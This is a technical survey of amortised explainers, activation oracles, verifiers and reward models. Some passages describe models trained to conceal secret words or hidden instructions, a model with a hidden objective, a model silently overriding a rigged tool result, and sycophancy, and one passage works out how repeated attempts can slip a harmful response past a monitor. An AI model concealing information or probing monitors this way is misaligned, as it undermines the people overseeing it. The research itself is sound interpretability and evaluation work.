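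Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for the images, so Jethani and colleagues tested how each method ranked image patches by importance. On CIFAR-10, they removed patches, starting with those ranked most important, and averaged the classifier's accuracy across the removals. The average was 0.42 with FastSHAP's ranking and 0.54 with that of a KernelSHAP version that hid patches in the same way, so FastSHAP had found more of the patches the classifier needed. When they added the most important patches first, KernelSHAP did better, averaging 0.86 against FastSHAP's 0.78.

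### Training on noisy answers

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, used ordinary regression on rough sampling estimates. If an estimate $\tilde\phi(x)$ is right on average, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \phi_\theta(x) - \tilde\phi(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \phi_\theta(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde\phi(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2.$$

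The last term is the noise in the labels, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the best network is the same as with exact labels. A network that learns from many similar requests can predict about 37 for part A even if its labels are 12 or 78. Noise slows training, but a systematic error in the labels makes the network learn the wrong function. Covert and colleagues confirmed this when they tried a biased estimator and got poor results.

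They tested the method on images divided into 196 patches. The network's predictions were much more accurate than its training labels, and about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the labels had used roughly a tenth as many. To compare the two with equal computation, they gave KernelSHAP 2,440 samples per image and the network's labels 2,257, with the difference covering the computation used for training. The network had lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images.

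A related experiment estimated how much each training image contributes to a classifier's accuracy. With only five samples per image, the raw estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.58, and the network's predictions at 0.81. The network did almost as well on images outside its training set, though these came from the same collection.

More recent work extends the approach to other models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an explainer for text classifiers. The explainer learns from sampled scores and then needs no further runs of the classifier on altered text. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains one explainer for neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another. It uses several grid resolutions so that the explainer isn't tied to one.

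### Measuring the gap case by case

An explainer of this kind can output any list of numbers, so its whole distance from the exact Shapley values is an amortisation gap. To measure this gap, researchers compute the exact values for small problems and estimate them for larger ones by running a sampler for a long time. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a stricter reference by computing provable bounds on the exact values for a neural network.

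In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) compared a trained explainer's attributions with those from long sampling runs and showed that the error can vary widely between inputs. For one restaurant review that a classifier had judged negative, the explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Its squared error was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.11 for that dataset. They then used a second network to predict the explainer's error. In the half of the reviews with the smallest predicted errors, the average error was below 0.07. On a dataset of toxic text, the same selection reduced the average from 0.032 to below 0.007.

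With 12 random orders per text, per-query sampling was more accurate than the trained explainer on the reviews but less accurate on the toxic text.

The reference is exact only for a particular choice of $v$. Hiding a word could mean masking it, replacing it with a fixed value, or averaging over possible replacements, and each choice can give different Shapley values. FastSHAP kept its speed advantage with three such choices. A small gap between its estimates and the reference doesn't show that the choice of $v$ was sensible.

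### Explanations in words

Language models can also learn to predict the results of experiments on a model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which replaces one of a model's activations with one from a different input. For example, researchers might run the model on "Paris is the capital of", insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and check whether the answer changes from France to Italy. A copy of the model learned to predict whether the output would change, and to what. In a second task, it predicted the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question.

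| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching, fully correct | Hint removal, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The real experiment is always correct, so the trained explainer's error rates are 36.0% and 16.6%. The explainer saves little computation on this task, because one patching experiment takes only a run or two of the model. It saves more when describing a feature, which normally requires running the model on many texts to see what activates the feature. But the reference descriptions for that task are less reliable. When Li and colleagues tested how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, the explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the reference descriptions it was trained on (45.1 against 43.3).

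Other recent work also uses questions with known answers. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) trains models on questions such as which specialised subnetwork a layer ranked highest for a given word. *PRISM* (2026) has an interpreter use only the activations from a model's response to list the instructions the model is following, then compares that list with a known one.

### Activation oracles

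An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, they add an activation vector $v$ from the studied model to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

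$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer. It generates several tokens, but it doesn't run any experiments on the studied model.

Training used about a million examples. In around 60% of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. The rest were questions about system prompts (the developer's instructions to a model) and yes/no questions about properties of a text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

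Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information, none of which had been used in the oracles' training. Some of these models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Researchers had tuned the earlier methods by hand for each task, in pipelines of up to four steps, whereas the oracle needed one question. But on one of the three concealment tasks, a method that didn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

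The oracle and a slower method for finding out what fine-tuning had changed in a model both scored about 2 out of 5. That score means they identified the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The slower method needed about 100 trial runs to tune.

### Why an oracle's gap is hard to measure

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it may have misread the activations, or they may not have contained the information. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a name and asked for those facts. Accuracy was about 14% for open-weight models. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of direct, open-ended questions correctly, but were near chance on yes/no versions. Nobody knows how many of the facts were recoverable from those activations, so the oracle's share of the error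 is also unknown.

Correct answers are ambiguous too. Most of the training examples involve predicting nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that text, which a model given the text could do without the activations. Researchers call this text inversion.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an activation oracle on 54 pairs of identical text segments. In each pair, one segment came from a model working on a complete problem and the other from a model whose problem lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave both segments the same classification in 53 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact. In another test, about half of its answers were too vague to be useful.

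An oracle's answer can also come from its own weights rather than from the activations it is given. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from the original model.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from several layers. Its score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Oracles trained for specific tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The paper attributes some earlier poor results to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its relative confidence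 in "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The tendency to answer "No" can't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' result of 0.60 on a similar task, because they had already used that kind of score.

Extra computation reduced the share of false answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues also sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Of these, 94.3% were right, but they made up only 19.4% of all cases.

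Some domains provide better ground truth for checking an explainer's answers. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains an oracle on activations from an image generator and checks its answers against the finished image. Some questions concern details that the prompt didn't specify, such as the colour of a letter, so the oracle can't answer them just by recovering the prompt.

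### Checking an explanation by reconstruction

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train their explainer without labels. One language model describes an activation $h$ in words, and a second tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that give a small error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. This error, like an SAE's reconstruction error, can be computed for any new case.

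A description can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false claims. During training, the share of activation variation that the descriptions captured rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

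The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check with slower methods. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 to Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features influenced one particular output, supported this.

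AI agents also used the tool to investigate a model with a hidden objective. With it, they could find the root cause without access to the model's training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help.

The method uses a lot of compute for a trained explainer, because it writes about 500 tokens per activation. Running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which tokens to examine. In one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. The model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in the resulting descriptions than in its own written reasoning.

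## How extra computation improves a verdict, and where it stops

Bauer and colleagues' activation oracle was right more often when its repeated answers agreed. Judges can also benefit from test-time compute (computation during judging rather than during training). A judge can reason for longer, give several verdicts to be put to a vote or averaged, check an answer step by step, or compare it with other answers. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers know the right answers and can count a judge's mistakes. They usually call such a judge a verifier. It is less certain how far the results apply to judgements about harm, which often have no agreed answer.

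### Reasoning before the verdict

A conventional verifier is a classifier that reads a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version answers immediately, and another first writes out a check of the solution. To make training examples for grade-school problems, the researchers gave a language model a reference solution, had it write checks, and kept those that reached the right verdict.

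In one test problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for subscribing to both. The solution calculated $8 for the pair instead of $16. The conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning verifier found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

Gemini 1.0 Pro got 73% of a set of grade-school problems right with a single solution, and 93.4% when the reasoning verifier chose among several. When verifiers trained only on these problems judged harder ones, the reasoning verifier beat the classifier by 0.5 percentage points on elementary mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. The version that answered immediately did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from the written reasoning.

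Reasoning can also lower accuracy, as Wu and colleagues found on easy cases. A longer chain of reasoning has more places for a mistake, and an early mistake can carry through to the verdict because each step builds on the text before it.

### The arithmetic of voting

Zhang and colleagues' verifier wrote 32 separate checks of each solution and averaged the scores. To see what this can achieve, suppose that each verdict on a case is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For odd $k$, the majority of $k$ verdicts is right with probability

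$$B_k(p) = \sum_{i > k/2} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}.$$

| Chance that one verdict is right | 1 vote | 5 votes | 9 votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 27% | 0% |
| 80% on three quarters of cases, 40% on the rest | 70% | 79% | 80% | 75% |

Voting removes noise, but it amplifies a bias that the verdicts share. The judge in the last row is right 70% of the time overall, like the judge in the second row, but gains much less from voting. Its accuracy peaks at about 80% with 11 votes and then falls towards 75%, as it becomes right on all the easier cases and wrong on all the others.

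Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, models repeated verdicts by giving each candidate answer its own probability of acceptance. As the number of votes grows, the majority accepts exactly those answers whose probability is above one half. More votes therefore don't remove errors that the verdicts share, just as averaging several networks doesn't remove errors that the networks share.

On a benchmark from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), voting raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. Each entry has a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the model has to identify which is which. Using five votes instead of one verdict raised the accuracy of o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, from 84.5% to 92%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 43.2% to 35.4%. If the verdicts had been independent and each model's starting accuracy had been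 the same on every case, five votes would have given 97% and 37%.

More recent results show similarly limited gains. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. A majority vote of 15 independent verdicts with the same starting accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. The paper attributes the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder cases. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found only modest gains in creative writing from voting over 5 or 16 reasoned verdicts.

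Consistent results are not a sign of accuracy either. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a model that judged its own coding attempts had an accuracy of about 18% in each of three runs. Its individual verdicts may still have changed from run to run, if the changes cancelled out.

Votes from different models may be correlated too. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Let $T_k$ be the share of correct answers that a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts, and $F_k$ the share of wrong answers. For a given problem, voting makes an accepted answer less likely to be correct exactly when

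$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger, so the condition holds for the pooled data. But in practice the effect was close to zero, because voting helped on some problems and hurt on others. On graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, with the largest gain when there were 64 candidates to choose from.

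### Finer scores and narrower questions

Judges that give whole-number scores often rate two answers equally. This happened in 27% of Kwok and colleagues' comparisons. They avoided ties by using the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible score. If $p(v)$ is the probability of score $v$, the refined score is the average

$$R = \sum_v p(v)\, v.$$

In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. It checked its new query against the real database in only one of two attempts. An ordinary judge with a scale of 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt in 12 of 100 runs and rated the two equally in the other 88. Breaking those ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct preferences. With averaged scores on the same scale, the judge preferred the correct attempt in 69 runs and the wrong one in 31. A 20-point scale raised correct preferences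 to 77.

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the refinement adds almost no computation. Across the benchmark, one refined score was as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones. A single verdict can therefore provide part of the benefit of repeated verdicts, if the output preserves the judge's uncertainty.

Kwok and colleagues also replaced the general question of whether an attempt was correct with three narrower ones, about the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and the three together were 78.3% accurate. *FineVerify* (2026) similarly checks each candidate answer from information-seeking agents against detailed sub-questions. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Having a model combine all the attempts brought no further improvement between 12 and 16 attempts.

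Splitting an answer into pieces can make the verdict less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues had a verifier check pieces of mathematical solutions in separate conversations, it rejected 19% of correct solutions, up from 14%, and accepted 23% of incorrect ones, up from 17%. Kwok and colleagues instead show the judge the whole attempt each time and change only the question.

### Checking each step

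A process verifier, or process reward model, judges every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This can locate a mistake, but the verifier's own errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. It accepts only 82% of correct ten-step solutions, since $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, and 17% of those with one wrong step.

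Conventional process verifiers output a number for each step and need many labelled steps for training. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a generative type that writes a critique of each step and bases its judgement on that critique. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran (2025) built one by fine-tuning a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They used 8,000 step labels or 1,000 synthetic examples. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, it outperformed conventional process verifiers trained on about 100 times as much data. The model's existing reasoning ability replaced most of the labels, but the verifier has to write a long check for every solution.

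Step labels can also come from repeated verification. *ScalePRM* (2025) starts with about 64,000 pairs of problems and attempted solutions. In one version, a model checks each solution 16 times, and a vote selects the check that becomes a training example. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The trained verifier can then do in one check what previously took 16, which is a form of amortised inference. But it may also learn any bias that all 16 checks share, as Covert and colleagues' explainers learned bias from their labels.

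### Comparing candidate answers

Zhao and colleagues combined several of these methods at large scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each solution up to 50 times. In every check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the best-scoring solutions had nearly equal scores but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. It looked for the point where the two solutions diverged and judged which was right at that point. Comparing solutions helps because language models often overlook errors unless told where to look, and a disagreement shows where a mistake might be.

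The table shows the number of questions answered correctly, from one run per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single answer | Most common of 200 answers | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, checking solutions separately did slightly worse than taking the most common answer, and verification did better only with the comparisons between solutions. The best candidates' scores averaged nearly 90%, which left little room for them to differ.

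On one AIME question, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. A vote over solutions would therefore pick 1, but the verifier scored the correct solution at 0.98 and the most common wrong answer at 0.36. A full run at this scale cost roughly $650 per question at the time, though discarding weak candidates early and using a smaller model for the checks reduced this to $12.

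Comparing every pair takes much more computation as the number of candidates grows. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a tournament. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours, so that each appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference for one position. They then compare every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

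With this method and five attempts per task, GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the success rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement to 84.4%.

### Solving or verifying

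The computation spent on checking could instead produce more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these uses at equal cost. If $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ the number of checks per solution, and $\lambda$ the length of a check relative to a solution, the total cost is proportional to

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

If each check is twice as long as a solution, 8 solutions with 32 checks each take as much computation as 520 solutions without checks. Earlier comparisons had counted only the solutions. By that measure, a trained reasoning verifier on Llama-3.1-8B needed only a quarter as many solutions to match a vote over answers. When Singhi and colleagues included the checks, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%.

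Verification was more useful on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. On AIME 2024, it almost doubled the vote's success rate but used 256 times the computation. A model trained to verify needed up to 16 times less computation than one without that training to reach the same performance.

Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget $C$, the best number of solutions grows as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. A budget ten times as large should therefore be spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many checks of each. Iyengar's later tests suggest that no such rule works everywhere. Using one check per solution was nearly optimal on competition mathematics but 2.6 percentage points below the best choice on graduate-level science questions. Using nine checks was 1.7 points below the best choice in mathematics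 and 3.8 points below it in science. Iyengar instead uses a small labelled sample to estimate how best to divide the budget between solutions and checks. This method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight across the settings tested.

A monitor usually receives a single response to judge, so extra computation can only go into verification. Rejecting too much also does harm when there is no alternative answer. In Iyengar's tests on software issues, filtering single attempts with a verifier reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions.

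### False positives under repeated sampling

Generating more candidates makes it likelier that one is correct, but it also produces more wrong answers that can pass the check. Suppose that a candidate is correct with probability $p$, and that the verifier accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, Iyengar shows that its chance of success with $N$ candidates is

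$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. The chance of success therefore can't exceed $a/s$, however many candidates there are.

For example, let $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$. The success rate is 9% with one candidate and 32% with ten, and it cannot exceed 33% however many candidates are added. Ten candidates include a correct one 65% of the time, but the verifier selects a correct one in only about half of those cases. Halving the false acceptance rate to 0.1 would raise the limit to 50%.

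The same arithmetic applies when someone keeps trying to get a harmful response past a monitor. If the monitor misses 2% of harmful responses, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 87%.

The rate of false acceptances also depends on which model wrote the answers. Stroebl and colleagues found in 2024 that wrong programs from stronger models pass incomplete tests more often, and Iyengar confirmed this. On one programming benchmark, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Wrong answers from a stronger model also passed a fixed threshold more often with 16 of the 19 scalar reward models tested. That difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each answering model. Developers therefore need to remeasure a verifier's errors whenever the model it checks changes.

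Zhao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this pessimism. On questions with at least one correct candidate, their verifier chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew, even with the same number of checks per candidate. The researchers suggest that a larger pool contains better-written correct candidates, which are easier to verify. Their system also picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of any accepted one, so its limit depends on how often the highest scores belong to correct candidates.

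Choosing the answer with the highest score can be better or worse than picking at random among accepted answers. Iyengar tested this with a scoring method that combines several verifiers. On competition mathematics, it reached 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts. On science questions, it reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single verdict per candidate.

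### How accurate a reward model must be for search

A reward model can also guide the search for an answer by scoring partial solutions. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many partial solutions at once. After each step, it tends to copy those whose scores have risen and drop those whose scores have fallen, and the language model then extends each one that remains. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) works out how accurate the scores must be for such a search to be efficient.

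Let $V(s_{1:t})$ be the score of a partial solution after $t$ steps. A perfect score already takes account of everything that might follow, so it equals the average score after one more step:

$$V(s_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{1:t+1})\big].$$

An approximate reward model violates this equation. Its Bellman error $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number for which the two sides never differ by more than a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$. If a partial proof scores 0.5 and its two equally likely continuations score 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.2.

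Zhu and Lu prove that for solutions of $T$ steps, any search method needs computation that grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ in the worst case, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the reward model's scores for partial solutions. For 100 steps, this factor is about 2 if the error is 1%, about 575 if it is 10%, and about 500 billion if it is 50%. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids this exponential growth if the error is at most of order $1/T$, and its computation then grows only as $T^2$. Longer solutions therefore require more accurate scores at every step. Because these are worst-case results and $\varepsilon$ covers every possible partial solution, a reward model with a large error may still work well on ordinary problems.

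Following a single partial solution and choosing each next part according to the scores takes less computation, but errors build up. The output can differ from the intended distribution by up to $2T\varepsilon$ (on a scale where 1 is the maximum). Zhu and Lu correct this by repeatedly generating complete solutions and accepting or rejecting each one with a probability that compensates for the bias. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

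In this theory, a search succeeds if it samples solutions in line with their final scores. The theory assumes those scores are correct, so its guarantees don't cover a reward model that gives high scores to flawed but complete solutions. A more efficient search would also find those flawed solutions more reliably.

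## Scalar reward models and reward models that reason

A search that scores many partial solutions usually uses a scalar reward model, because writing a judgement of each one would take far more computation. Researchers have mainly used fixed sets of response pairs with known preferences to test whether written judgements are more accurate. Their results conflict, partly because few of the studies compare reward models that differ only in their reasoning.

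### Training a scalar reward model

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a linear layer. If $h(x, y)$ is the model's internal vector at the end of prompt $x$ and response $y$, the score is $r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$. The training data are pairs in which annotators preferred response $y^+$ to response $y^-$. The formula given earlier for the probability of a preference is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

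$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the scores reversed, the loss would be 1.17, and the gradient pushing the scores apart would be more than twice as large. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly.

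Adding 5 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix an absolute scale. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating such scores as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration. If the data contain ratings or correctness labels instead of comparisons, developers can train the same architecture by regression or classification.

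### Training a reasoning judge

A general language model can act as a reasoning judge with only a prompt. To improve it, developers often begin with distillation, training it to reproduce judgements written by a stronger model. PairJudge RM, a 7-billion-parameter model that compares solutions to mathematical problems, learned from judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Reinforcement learning needs only the preference labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

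1. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, each ending in a verdict.
2. Judgement $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward $\bar R$ and divides by its standard deviation $s$, which gives $A_i = (R_i - \bar R)/s$.
4. It makes every token of a judgement more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

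If six of eight verdicts are right, each right verdict gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the pair.

This method rewards bad reasoning whenever the verdict is right. In mathematics, a wrong derivation rarely leads to the correct answer, but a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reasoning judge. These figures may be too high, because a critique that found a real fault the human reviewer hadn't mentioned could count as flawed.

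To fix this, the researchers gave an extra reward to critiques that matched the human ones, but only if the verdict was also right. Two judges trained this way were more accurate on held-out pairs than when trained with rewards for verdicts alone. Few datasets include human critiques, so they also trained a scalar model to read a critique and predict the reward.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, learned through reinforcement learning to write the principles it will apply before it writes a critique. This lets it judge a poem and a proof by different criteria. After the critique, it scores each response separately.

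### One prompt and two responses

Suppose a user asks for a script to scan their home network. Response A supplies one, and response B refuses. A scalar model scores the prompt with A at 1.2 and the prompt with B at 0.4. This takes two forward passes and gives the same numbers every time.

A pairwise reasoning judge reads the prompt and both responses together. It might write that people are allowed to scan their own networks, check whether A's script would work, and conclude that B's refusal is unnecessary before ending with "A". Each token it writes takes another forward pass. The verdict could change on a second run or if the responses were in the opposite order.

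A scalar model needs one more score for each additional response, and the scores always produce a consistent ranking. A pairwise judge has to compare responses with one another, and it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Turning thinking on and off

The best-controlled evidence that reasoning helps comes from models that can judge with or without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, and presented every pair in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. The rubric and the worked examples were added to the prompt with thinking turned off.

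| Category | No thinking | Rubric | Seven worked examples | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 96.1 |
| Relative computation (FLOPs) | 1 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised the average score by 10.5 percentage points, and by about 10 points in the two smaller models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, so thinking did not make up for its lack of ability.

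On safety, a rubric helped the two larger models more than thinking did. The rubric described what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. According to the paper, this is because safety judgements depend on applying a specific policy, which the rubric supplied.

The researchers also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts. They reversed the order of the responses, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed one to "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert", or made the worse response longer. Average consistency was about 85% without thinking and 91% with it. Consistency was lowest when the worse response was made longer, at 74% without thinking and 83% with it.

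Liu and colleagues' survey includes a similar test, in which Qwen3-8B judged whether solutions were correct. Thinking raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on code, but only from 69.4% to 71.0% on mathematics. Thinking improved its problem-solving much more, raising its success rate on a set of mathematics and coding problems from 25% to 66%.

These experiments isolate the effect of thinking, but both versions are prompted judges, so the results don't show how either would compare with a trained scalar model.

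### DeepSeek-GRM and repeated judgements

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) collects published results for DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that reasons, and for an earlier scalar model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. On the four benchmarks for which DeepSeek-GRM has scores, the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 70.8 and the scalar model averaged 72.3. DeepSeek-GRM did better on a benchmark of real users' preferences (65.3 against 63.6) but worse on RewardBench (88.5 against 94.3). DeepSeek-GRM's average rose to 72.8 when a second model helped to combine several of its judgements.

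A scalar model can't improve by voting, because repeating the calculation gives the same score. In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of voting on 1,563 pairs of responses to questions about videos. With nine votes instead of one, accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 14.3 for R1-Reward, a judge trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Reward's base model gained only 5.5 points, but with up to 21 votes, the accuracy of R1-Reward and its base model approached a similar limit.

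Some of these gains may only make up for accuracy lost through sampling. Zhang and colleagues increased the randomness of the models' output to get varied verdicts. For one judge with 72 billion parameters, voting at this setting never matched the accuracy of a single answer generated without randomness. With less randomness, nine votes did slightly better than the single answer.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

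The strongest evidence for scalar models comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained them with only the Bradley–Terry loss, after filtering 40 million preference pairs from public sources down to 26 million.

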